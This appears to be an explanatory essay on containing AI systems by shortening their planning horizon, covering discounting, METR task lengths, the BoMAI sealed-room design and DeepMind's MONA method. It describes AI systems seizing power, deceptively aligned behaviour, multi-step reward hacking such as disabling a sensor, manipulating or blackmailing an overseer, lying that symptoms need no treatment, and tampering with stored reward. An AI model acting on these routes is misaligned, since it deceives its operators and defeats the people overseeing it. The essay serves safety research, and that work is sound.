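# Limiting the planning horizon of AI systems as a way to contain them

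## How training gives an AI system a planning horizon

An AI system's planning horizon is how far ahead a result can be and still affect the system's choices. Only a system with a long horizon will accept a sacrifice now for a larger gain much later. Some AI safety researchers propose keeping the horizon short to contain systems whose work people can no longer fully check. Gathering power, tampering with oversight and feigning good behaviour all require some immediate sacrifice and bring most of their benefits later, so a system that gave no weight to later results would have little reason to do any of them. Researchers call such a system myopic, or short-sighted, and its opposite non-myopic, or far-sighted.

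A developer can set a planning horizon for the training process, but training produces a neural network with billions of adjusted numbers, and no single number sets how far ahead the network plans. Any proposal to limit horizons therefore has to begin with what training rewards, and over what span of time.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far. After each action, the training process may issue a reward, a number that rates that step. An episode is one bounded run of training, such as a single game or coding task. The return from a given step is the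 sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode, and the value function gives the policy's average return from each state.

Training runs the policy through many episodes. It adjusts the network to make an action more likely in similar states when the return was higher than the value function predicted, and less likely when the return was lower. The policy learns foresight this way without any explicit instruction to plan, because an action's return depends on what happens after it. A chess move that gives away the queen loses material immediately, but if checkmate follows eight moves later, the return is high and training makes the move more likely.

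Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, write the ordinary objective in a form that makes the source of foresight visible. In each state s, the policy should pick the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

r(s, a) + expected v(s′)

Here r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, and v is the value function. Only the second term accounts for future rewards. Without it, the result is what programmers call a greedy policy, one that takes the highest immediate reward available.

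That second term can lead a system to act in ways well beyond what people can follow. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly from the results of whole games. In its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no human judge could have predicted how good the move was. This did no harm in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what people want, a move they don't understand might be a discovery or might exploit a mistake in the reward, and they may not be able to tell which.

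### Discounting and cut-offs

Designers rarely want a reward in the distant future to count exactly as much as one now. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future:

Return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or refuse it and receive 10 ten steps later. Waiting is worth 10 × γ¹⁰, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.794. At γ = 0.9 the delayed reward is worth about 3.5 now, and at 0.8 it is worth 1.07, so the agent waits in both cases. At 0.79 it is worth 0.95, so the agent takes the immediate reward.

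Engineers often convert a discount factor into a number of steps with the formula 1/(1 − γ), which gives a hundred steps for 0.99 and five for 0.8. This number can mislead, because discounting shrinks distant rewards but never to zero, so a large enough reward can still outweigh an immediate one. The agent in the example had γ = 0.8, which gives a five-step horizon by this formula, yet it waited ten steps. Even at γ = 0.5, a reward of 1,025 ten steps away outweighs a reward of 1 now. This matters if the worry is that an AI system will seize power, because the payoff could be enormous.

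With a hard cut-off, the training process instead counts the rewards of the present step and the next M steps in full, and ignores all later rewards. In the example, the reward of 10 counts in full if M = 10. If M = 9, it is ignored, as even a reward of ten million would be in its place. The two schemes are equivalent when γ = 0 and M = 0, because both then count only the present step's reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this an effective horizon of one because they include the present step in the count.

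Whether the cut-off moves with the agent also matters. Suppose an agent always counts rewards up to nine steps ahead, and must choose between a reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of 10 at step 10. At step 0, the larger reward is ten steps away, outside the window, so the agent plans to take the smaller one. At step 1, the larger reward is inside the window, so the agent changes its plan and waits. Smooth discounting never produces this reversal, because each passing step changes the value of both options by the same factor.

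Most reinforcement learning uses a fixed cut-off, the end of the episode. The discount factor applies at each step within an episode, and the sum of rewards leaves out later episodes entirely. In a board game, this boundary is real because nothing on the board carries over to the next game. If an agent acts in the outside world, where its actions in one episode can alter the conditions of the next, the boundary exists only in how rewards are counted.

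### From next-word prediction to whole tasks

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, a stage without rewards. The network processes an enormous body of text and at each position predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training scores each prediction by the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The text already exists, so a prediction cannot change later tokens to make them easier to predict, and training gives it no credit for later steps.

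Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In its earlier form for chatbots, a person, or a model that imitates people's ratings, scored each reply as a whole. Each episode was a single reply, so training credited every word for the quality of the whole reply but not for how the conversation went afterwards.

Developers have since moved on to training models on whole tasks. A model might receive a faulty program, read the code, change it, run the tests, find that two still fail, and try again, perhaps through hundreds of steps. The reward comes at the end and depends on whether the tests pass. Training spreads this reward back over all the steps, usually with little or no discounting, so a decision in the first minute can get credit for a result hours later. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists both pre-training and reinforcement learning among the research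 efforts behind the model.

Rewarding an AI system for completing whole tasks probably lengthens its planning horizon most where results are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

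A single model can thus pass through training stages that credit an action over one token, one reply and one long task. One cannot tell from the list of stages which of them shapes what the finished model pursues.

### Five things called a horizon

People use "horizon" for at least five different quantities, and arguments about containment go wrong when they slide from one to another.

- The *optimisation horizon* is how many later steps' rewards the training process credits to an action. Developers choose it and can look it up in their own code.
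- The *goal horizon* is how far ahead lie the outcomes that the trained system itself pursues. Nobody sets it directly.
- The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead the system can foresee the results of an action with useful accuracy.
- *Task length* is how long a task the system can complete, measured in the time a skilled person needs for it.
- The *reach of effects* is how long the consequences of the system's actions last, whether or not the system or anyone else foresaw them.

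People who want to contain AI systems by shortening their horizon mainly want the systems to have a short goal horizon. They can control the optimisation horizon, but shortening it does not necessarily shorten the goal horizon.

A chess engine that receives a position and returns one move can still have a long planning horizon. If it learned from the results of complete games, its optimisation horizon runs to the end of the game. It predicts many moves ahead when it searches, and it chooses moves to reach checkmate, which may be forty moves away. Asking for a single move limits only the engine's output. The engine is harmless because its model of the world contains only a board and pieces, with no people who might switch it off. Its effects also end with the game, unless someone uses it to cheat in a tournament. Answering one question at a time is therefore poor evidence that a system is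 myopic in any sense that matters for safety.

A language model that has had only pre-training has an optimisation horizon of a single token. Yet it can write a paragraph that makes a claim, supports it and reaches a conclusion, so it is easy to overestimate that horizon. Farquhar and colleagues use this case to show that short-sighted training can still produce behaviour that is coherent over a longer stretch. This is probably because people planned the paragraphs in the training text, and a network has to track where planned text is heading to predict the next word well. Coherence over two hundred words is therefore evidence that the network predicts well, but it gives little evidence about whether the network pursues a goal. The paragraph's effects may also last far longer than the time it took to write, for example if a reader follows its advice on a pension.

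An agent can run for a week without planning a week ahead. It consists of a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and a standing goal. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter's account of early access to that model, reports that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. If an agent spends the week on five hundred unrelated customer complaints that would each take a person ten minutes, the task length is ten minutes. If it spends the week moving a company's records to a new system, Monday's choices constrain Friday's, so the task is long. Even then, the model's training episodes may have lasted only a few hours, in which case no reward ever linked choices made days apart. The aim that spans the week could then be in the scaffold's written instructions, in the network, or in both. And if the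 agent deletes the only backup, how far the effects reach doesn't depend on how far ahead it was planning.

### What METR's task lengths measure

Task length is the only one of the five with a well-known number, which readers often mistake for a measure of how far ahead AI systems plan. The number comes from a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

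METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times independently and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, though the agent's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

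*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations of public models in November 2026, adding tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. METR needed longer tasks partly because the old set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, as it was still warning in May 2026. The original paper had put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America reports that the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

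The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed professionals were systematically too fast or too slow, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean a true one of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

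The numbers also vary greatly with the kind of work. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's developers wrote that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These differences reflect the system's competence at each kind of work, since how far ahead its goals extend would hardly change so much from one task to another.

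METR states that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

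METR sets the goal of each task, gives the model instructions and a criterion for success, and stops scoring when the attempt ends. A model that cared only about finishing the task would get the same score as one that did equally good work as a step towards an aim years away. Skill and ambition are also independent in people. A building contractor can run a two-year project well without caring what happens to the house after handover, and a child who cannot finish a jigsaw may want to be an astronaut at thirty.

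Task length and goal horizon could still rise together in practice. Developers who want models to finish day-long tasks have a reason to reward them over day-long episodes, which might lead the models to pursue longer-term goals. But that link would come from how the models are trained, and a chart of task lengths cannot show whether it exists.

### Where the proposal came from

Two kinds of failure, multi-step reward hacking and deceptive alignment, give people a reason to want short horizons. Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want, as when a chatbot that learns from users' ratings starts flattering them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it among five practical research problems about accidents. It is multi-step when it requires several actions together, as when an agent first disables a sensor and then collects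 reward for something the sensor would have caught. Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. A system that did this would need goals that reach beyond the training episode, because its good behaviour would serve those goals only afterwards.

In 2014 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, described the earliest version of the proposal, under the name "approval-directed agents" rather than in terms of horizons. His essay, copied on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, starts from the observation that most thinking about AI safety had concerned how to make sure that machines that pursue goals have good ones. Christiano's alternative, summarized in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, is an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection".

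Christiano compared this with the more familiar design, in which engineers write a utility function U that scores how good each outcome is, and build an agent to maximise it. That agent has to care about the future as far ahead as U covers. V scores a single action, so any concern the agent shows for the future has to come through the operator's opinion of that action. The appeal was partly practical. Someone who judges actions one at a time may need to be only somewhat more capable than the agent and can correct mistakes as they appear, whereas someone who judges outcomes directly must get the goal exactly right and, in principle, be able to judge the whole future. Christiano acknowledged that a formal version would still have to define "the operator" and "upon reflection".

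Between 2019 and 2021 the discussion moved to the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where safety researchers post, and myopia became a subject in its own right. Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how training could produce a system that optimises some consequences of its actions while ignoring others. Evan Hubinger, at the same institute, treated myopia as a property that developers would have to verify inside the trained model, since a model could do well in short-sighted training without being short-sighted. Richard Ngo was more sceptical of the approach. He argued in 2020 that if the foresight has to come from the overseer's approval, the overseer has the hard job of predicting long-run consequences, and it is unclear how much safety the short-sighted part of the training adds.

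These exchanges consisted almost entirely of arguments and thought experiments. Tests of training methods followed from 2025, when Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on language models and small simulated grid worlds. MONA rewards only the current step and relies on an overseer for foresight.

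## The argument that a short horizon limits harm

The argument for containing AI systems by shortening their planning horizons has four premises. A system is "misaligned" here if its goals differ from what its developers or users want.

1. The worst harms from a misaligned system need steps that pay off only later.
2. A system that gives later results no weight has no reason to take such steps.
3. Developers can build such a system.
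4. It would be useful enough for people to use it in place of a far-sighted one.

Premises 1 and 2 concern what a truly short-sighted system would do, so they can largely be tested by reasoning. Premises 3 and 4 concern what training produces and what people will tolerate. They have not yet been tested, and testing them requires evidence from real systems. The arguments for premises 1 and 2 do not make premises 3 and 4 more likely.

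### Why seizing power takes a long horizon

Premise 1 comes from an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, summarise it as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve goals of any kind. They apply it to an agent that people reward for completing tasks. A capable enough agent could get more reward by taking control of whatever issues it, removing anyone able to interfere, and collecting the maximum for the rest of its existence.

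Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work. Seizing control would take 100 steps, during which it would receive nothing, and would then bring 1 per step. Over T steps, honest work yields 0.8T and seizing control yields T − 100, so seizing control yields more only if the agent counts more than 500 steps. With a hard cut-off at 400 steps, it would keep working honestly. The threshold depends on the circumstances, though. If honest work yielded only 0.2 per step, seizing control would yield more if the agent counted more than 125 steps.

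Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, raise a similar worry based on how training works. They argue that strong optimisation favours behaviour that keeps more high-scoring courses of action open, and that a system has more of these if it keeps running and becomes more capable. Human controls close some of them off, so optimisation also favours resisting the controls. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute how inevitable this is. Even if the argument is right, it gives a system that ignores later results no reason to resist, because open options matter only for what the system does with them later.

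### Harm that fits inside a short horizon

Premise 1 is most plausible for harms that people would resist. A system trying to take control against opposition would probably have to gather resources, hide what it was doing and wait for a good moment. Other serious harms need no preparation by the system, so a horizon limit does not prevent them. An agent with the right permissions can delete a hospital's records with one command. A model can provide the design of a pathogen in a single reply, and the person who asked for it supplies the plan.

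Speed is a further problem because horizons are measured in steps or stop at the end of an episode, while harm happens in ordinary time. An agent that takes one action per second takes 3,600 in an hour. A person who spends ten minutes on each action would need fifteen 40-hour weeks to take as many. If the agent counts reward to the end of an hour-long episode, a plan with thousands of steps fits inside its horizon. It would complete the 500 steps in the calculation above in a little over eight minutes. Whether a horizon is short enough therefore depends on how long the particular system would need to seize power, and that time probably shrinks as systems become faster and more capable.

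A system that ignores the future also has no reason to protect it. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), one reader imagined people asking a sealed system whether to develop wind energy. They follow its advice, which looks good, but the turbines kill birds and pests multiply. The system did not intend this, but it had no reason to avoid it, and it has stopped running by the time anyone could ask it to revise the advice.

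These cases narrow premise 1 without refuting it. A short horizon addresses the danger that a system will work patiently against the people in charge of it, but accidents, misuse and bad advice need other safeguards.

### What a short-sighted system still has reason to do

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) reduces the question behind premise 2 to a game with one button. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. If the agent multiplies the next episode's reward by a discount factor γ, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so it presses only when γ is below 0.1. A fully myopic agent that seeks reward has γ = 0 and should always press. An agent that doesn't press gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptively aligned system does.

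The game covers only deception that reduces the agent's immediate reward. If two versions of a program pass the same tests and earn the same reward, but one contains a hidden back door, a myopic coding agent gains nothing by including or omitting the back door, so its short horizon doesn't determine which version it writes. Deception can also increase immediate reward, as when an agent can earn its reward in the same step by reporting that a failed test passed.

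A misaligned system could also look well behaved without pretending. If it would copy private data whenever that raised its immediate reward, but never had the chance in training, it would pass every test and misbehave the first time it got the chance in use. Myopia helps a little here, because a far-sighted system might turn down small temptations to avoid discovery, while a myopic one should take any that earns more immediate reward than honest work. Testers who offer it enough temptations have a good chance of catching it.

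Xu and Hubinger raise the more basic difficulty that an agent can be myopic about any goal. An agent that cares, at each moment, only about not pressing the button will never press it, however myopic it is. One that wants only to do well at stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, would behave perfectly throughout training and still be unsafe. Every possible sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, because a goal can assign 1 to whatever the agent did at each step and 0 to everything else. Knowing that a system is myopic is therefore never enough to show that it is safe.

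They doubt that the extreme cases will matter in practice. Doing well at gradient descent is a more complicated objective than most that a developer would train for, and they expect no path of small improvements to lead a network to it. That seems a fair reply about contrived goals, but myopic goals that aren't contrived can also cause harm.

Xu and Hubinger's example of how this could happen is an imitator, a system that tries at each step only to do what a person would do. Such a system is attractive in theory because it would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier, for instance by giving someone a simple plan so that their actions are easier to copy. But suppose it sees a person buying paperclips, infers that people tend to acquire paperclips, and converts the universe into them. Its goal is harmless and its horizon is as short as it should be, but its beliefs about people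 are wrong, and they point out that myopia doesn't make a system's beliefs more accurate.

The paperclip imitator also shows how a myopic system can carry out a long project. It takes each step because it believes a person would take that step now. If that person has a plan, each step is part of the plan, so a system that copies the steps one after another will complete the plan without ever valuing its result. An accurate imitator of someone preparing a coup would prepare one too. Premise 2 is about the system's own reasons for acting, but if the system's goal refers to a far-sighted person, that person's reasons can also shape what it does.

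When an overseer's judgement supplies the reward, a system that maximises immediate approval also has an immediate reason to tamper with the overseer. Xu and Hubinger mention altering the overseer's brain chemistry, though flattery is a nearer-term risk. They had earlier used an approval-maximiser as their example of a system with good safety properties, arguing that people would approve only safe actions. A reader objected that this might be true of a system weaker than people, but that nothing supported it for one much better at finding actions that win approval. Xu and Hubinger then replaced the example with the imitator.

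Hiding information from the overseer is only a partial remedy. In an example adapted from Richard Ngo, an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the novel may persuade the overseer to approve the plan, but an overseer who doesn't read it is less able to predict the effects of publishing it. An overseer who refused approval whenever in doubt would limit the agent to actions with immediate and easily explained benefits.

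Premise 2 thus holds only in a restricted form. A system that gives no weight to later results has no reason of its own to accept a loss now to gain power later. It may still deceive people for an immediate gain, pursue a harmful goal one step at a time, or copy someone else's plan. Xu and Hubinger also describe ways an agent that cares only about the present could reason itself into serving the future, which would weaken even the restricted form.

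### A sealed room

Cohen and colleagues offer the most formal version of the containment argument. They set out to design an agent that could gain nothing from manipulation outside a single room, and to prove that it would eventually have no reason to seek power outside it. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually take over the source of its reward.

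BoMAI runs on a computer sealed in a room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but the button ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step then counts as a reward of 0. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. Cohen and colleagues say that the operator is needed to reward work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, and is not there as a safety measure.

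The room has to stop information as well as people. The design by Cohen and colleagues puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues judge the job much safer than coal mining and the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company. They also consider whether someone outside could track the operator's movements through the neutrinos the operator's body blocks, but find that a human body blocks only about one every few years.

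The informal argument assumes such a room. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. Gaining power outside the room therefore would not increase the reward it is maximising.

Cohen and colleagues point out two gaps in this argument. First, BoMAI has to learn how its world works, so for a time its model may predict that outside events can affect its reward. Second, the operator's rewards are stored as numbers in a computer's memory, and someone can change those numbers later. Even if BoMAI perfectly predicted the results of everything it actually does, its model might leave open the possibility of tricking the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that would alter the memory cell holding the current episode's reward.

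Two theories of the world would then compete. In the first, BoMAI's reward is the number the operator enters, and in the second, it is whatever number the computer stores. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both theories fit everything BoMAI sees. An agent that held the first theory would ignore the outside world, but an agent that held the second might try to influence it.

### Making the dangerous theory less likely

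The formal design addresses this problem through how BoMAI chooses a world-model, which is a program that takes the history so far and a proposed action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. BoMAI considers an enormous collection of world-models. Each starts with a prior weight, which is its plausibility to BoMAI before any evidence. BoMAI updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. At the start of an episode, it picks the most probable model and finds the plan that this model predicts will earn the most reward by the episode's end.

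In some episodes a human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is proportional to BoMAI's expected information gain from the mentor, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the probability falls towards zero.

The prior weights favour models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. Each model has a limited memory that it can use during an episode and an unlimited memory that it can use only between episodes. A model that uses ℓ cells of the limited memory gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight, other things being equal. A model in which the reward is whatever the operator enters can postpone simulating the outside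 world until the episode is over. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

A program can also store information in its internal states, which the 2019 penalty on memory cells did not count. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) adds the logarithm of the number of states to the memory count, because doubling the states is equivalent to adding one cell.

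### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1.

With enough experience, the model that BoMAI picks becomes almost perfectly accurate about the results of the actions BoMAI actually takes. If β is small enough, the chosen model will also, with high probability, eventually use no more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world would. The proof assumes that any highly accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that, so a chosen model that meets the first two conditions must be benign.

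A companion theorem shows that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the human mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because it would draw every possible conclusion from what it observes, which no person comes close to doing.

### What the theorem needs

The results on ability and accuracy assume that the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are both among the possibilities BoMAI considers. To ensure this, BoMAI would have to consider so many possibilities that it would need to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no computer could do. Cohen and colleagues call the design wildly intractable and hope that its safety features will carry over to practical systems. Showing that they do would need a separate argument, because a practical system could consider only a small share of the possible models,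 and an accurate, benign one might not be among them.

The safety proof depends mostly on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is weak. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple control problems from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments, and took the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. Bigger problems tended to need bigger networks. The problem with 2 variables needed a network whose widest layer had 20 units, while two problems with 24 variables needed widest layers of 400 and 1,600. The fourfold gap between two problems with the same number of variables suggests that something besides size matters. The networks also choose actions, which doesn't require a full model of the environment. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to settle the matter, and that a better test would compare one environment with a larger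 one that contains it.

There is also reason to doubt the assumption. An operator who judges a proposed cancer treatment will imagine the trial that might follow. A model that predicts the operator's reward has to reproduce those thoughts, so it may need to represent much of the outside world during the episode anyway. A reader of Cohen's post made this objection to an earlier version, which penalised computing time instead of memory. Cohen replied that an accurate model would need to simulate far more of the outside world than the operator has in mind, so it would still take more computing time. The same reply could be made about memory, but nobody knows how much more memory an accurate model would need.

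The theorem also requires an untampered computer and a room that leaks nothing. Cohen and colleagues argue from known physics that such a room is possible, assuming that information travels only by matter, light or gravitational waves. One commenter would not trust any such room to contain a superintelligent system, because the system might understand physics better than its designers. The commenter added that an agent with no wish to leave doesn't need a secure room. Cohen disagreed, because in this design the room is the reason the agent has no outside goals. If outside events could change the episode's reward before it ended, an accurate agent would learn this and have a reason to influence those events.

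Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only from some unknown episode onwards. Christiano commented that this kind of safety is easier to obtain than it seems, because it assumes that nothing irreversible goes wrong at any finite time. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that they expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, and well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is a plausible guess, but the proof doesn't cover the order in which the agent learns things. The theorem also doesn't give a safe value of β, and finding one by trial and error would mean running agents that might not be safe.

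### What can still happen inside the room

With a benign world-model, BoMAI has no incentive to seek power outside the room, but it still has an incentive to influence the operator, who enters its rewards. Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI safety, pointed out that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind if that maximized its reward. Dai also found a case in which the door rule causes harm. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, an honest reply would send the operator out of the room and BoMAI would lose all its remaining reward, so it will answer no. Dai later suggested replacing the reward at every step with a single total that the operator could enter at any time, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room.

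More generally, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and these will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this problem tolerable because people can learn from it. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, better-informed operators can ask for another, and then ask in a separate episode for the strongest argument against the new one.

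Dai was less comfortable with repeated attempts. BoMAI might persuade the operator of a worldview in which it deserves high rewards, and the operator might then spread that worldview outside. Each time someone patches one form of manipulation and tries again, BoMAI might happen on another form that does lasting damage. Cohen answered that nothing in BoMAI's objective favours ideas that spread, and that catastrophes are unlikely to happen by accident when nothing is optimising for them. The lack of such optimisation lowers the risk of any one episode, but it doesn't bound the total risk over many.

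Cohen and colleagues take the risk of blackmail inside the room more seriously. BoMAI could demand high reward and threaten damage outside, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat because it doesn't care about the outside world. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works against open threats. But BoMAI is useful only if people act on some of its answers, and an operator may not be able to tell a harmful answer from a good one.

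Cohen and colleagues also sketch two variants meant to make answers correct as well as convincing. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards the agent for improving the operator's predictions. After reading the agent's text, the operator states a probability p for some event, and the agent's score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. If the event happens, moving the operator from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from about −0.69 to −0.11. The score depends on later events, but the agent models the record of those events as something its actions cannot change. Cohen and colleagues do not prove that either variant works.

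BoMAI meets premise 3 by definition, because its planning rule adds up only the rewards of one episode. Training does not give a neural network such a rule, so the theorem is no evidence that a trained network would have the same limit. Premise 4 is equally uncertain. Christiano expected that anyone who relied on answers that merely looked good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Another reader of Cohen's post predicted that owners would face strong pressure to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously.

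## Training one step at a time with far-sighted approval

To shorten a neural network's horizon, developers have to change what training rewards, because they cannot edit a planning rule as they could with BoMAI. The main attempt to do this is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It credits each action only with the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Google DeepMind released the method in January 2025, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

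MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be harder to catch than single bad actions. Early steps can spoil the evidence people would use to judge later ones, and a long run of steps can lead to situations nobody has seen before. The usual remedy is to change the reward after someone notices a hack, but MONA is meant to work even when nobody notices.

### Two sources of foresight

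MONA replaces the second term of the ordinary objective, the one that accounts for the future:

Ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected v(s′)

MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, for what the action achieves immediately, and rᴬ is the approval reward. In ordinary training, foresight comes from the rewards the agent later collects, whereas in MONA the overseer supplies it without seeing what followed.

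Suppose an agent emails a supplier to ask for a discount, and the supplier agrees three days later. Ordinary training would make the agent more likely to write the whole email again, including an odd sentence that persuaded the supplier for reasons nobody understood. Under MONA, the overseer reads the email and judges whether it is likely to help. The supplier's answer never changes the score, so the odd sentence raises the score only if the overseer sees how it would help.

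The overseer can put a lot of effort into judging an action. Approval might come from human ratings, from a model that imitates them, from written principles that another AI system applies, or from weeks of research into what the action would probably do. The agent can also explain its action first, although this gives it another chance to mislead the overseer. The action's observed result is the only evidence the overseer should not use.

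Feedback on every step is not enough by itself. Developers already give such feedback, called process supervision, but they usually still train the model to maximise the sum of the step rewards. Farquhar and colleagues stress in an online discussion of the paper that both training methods in their main experiments received identical feedback. The only difference was whether reward from later steps counted towards earlier ones. In Filan's 2025 podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the researchers, described the usual training of chatbots on human ratings as already close to MONA, because it scores one reply at a time.

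A developer can also choose something between the two methods. The M-step version uses a hard cut-off after M further steps and adds approval for what comes after:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹr_M + approval at step M + 1

M = 0 gives essentially the one-step method, and an M as long as the episode gives ordinary training. For values in between, rewards past the cut-off are not counted directly but can still influence the agent's choices. Suppose M = 2. The choice at step 0 counts the reward at step 2, but the agent will choose its action at step 2 partly for the reward at step 4. What happens at step 4 therefore affects the value of the choice at step 0. Farquhar and colleagues find this coupling hard to predict, though they think it is probably milder than optimising for the distant reward directly.

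### What the agent has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. These include the agent's decisions and the rewards it is trying to raise. The agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to one of those rewards.

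In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. Since every state leads to a reward that counts, the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The theorem is that a MONA agent has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately produces and the two rewards for that step. Later rewards do not count towards its present decision, so influencing later states would not raise any reward it is trying to increase.

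If an agent could disable a sensor at step 3 to collect undeserved reward at step 9, ordinary training would give it an incentive to do so. MONA would not, unless disabling the sensor also raised the agent's reward or approval at step 3.

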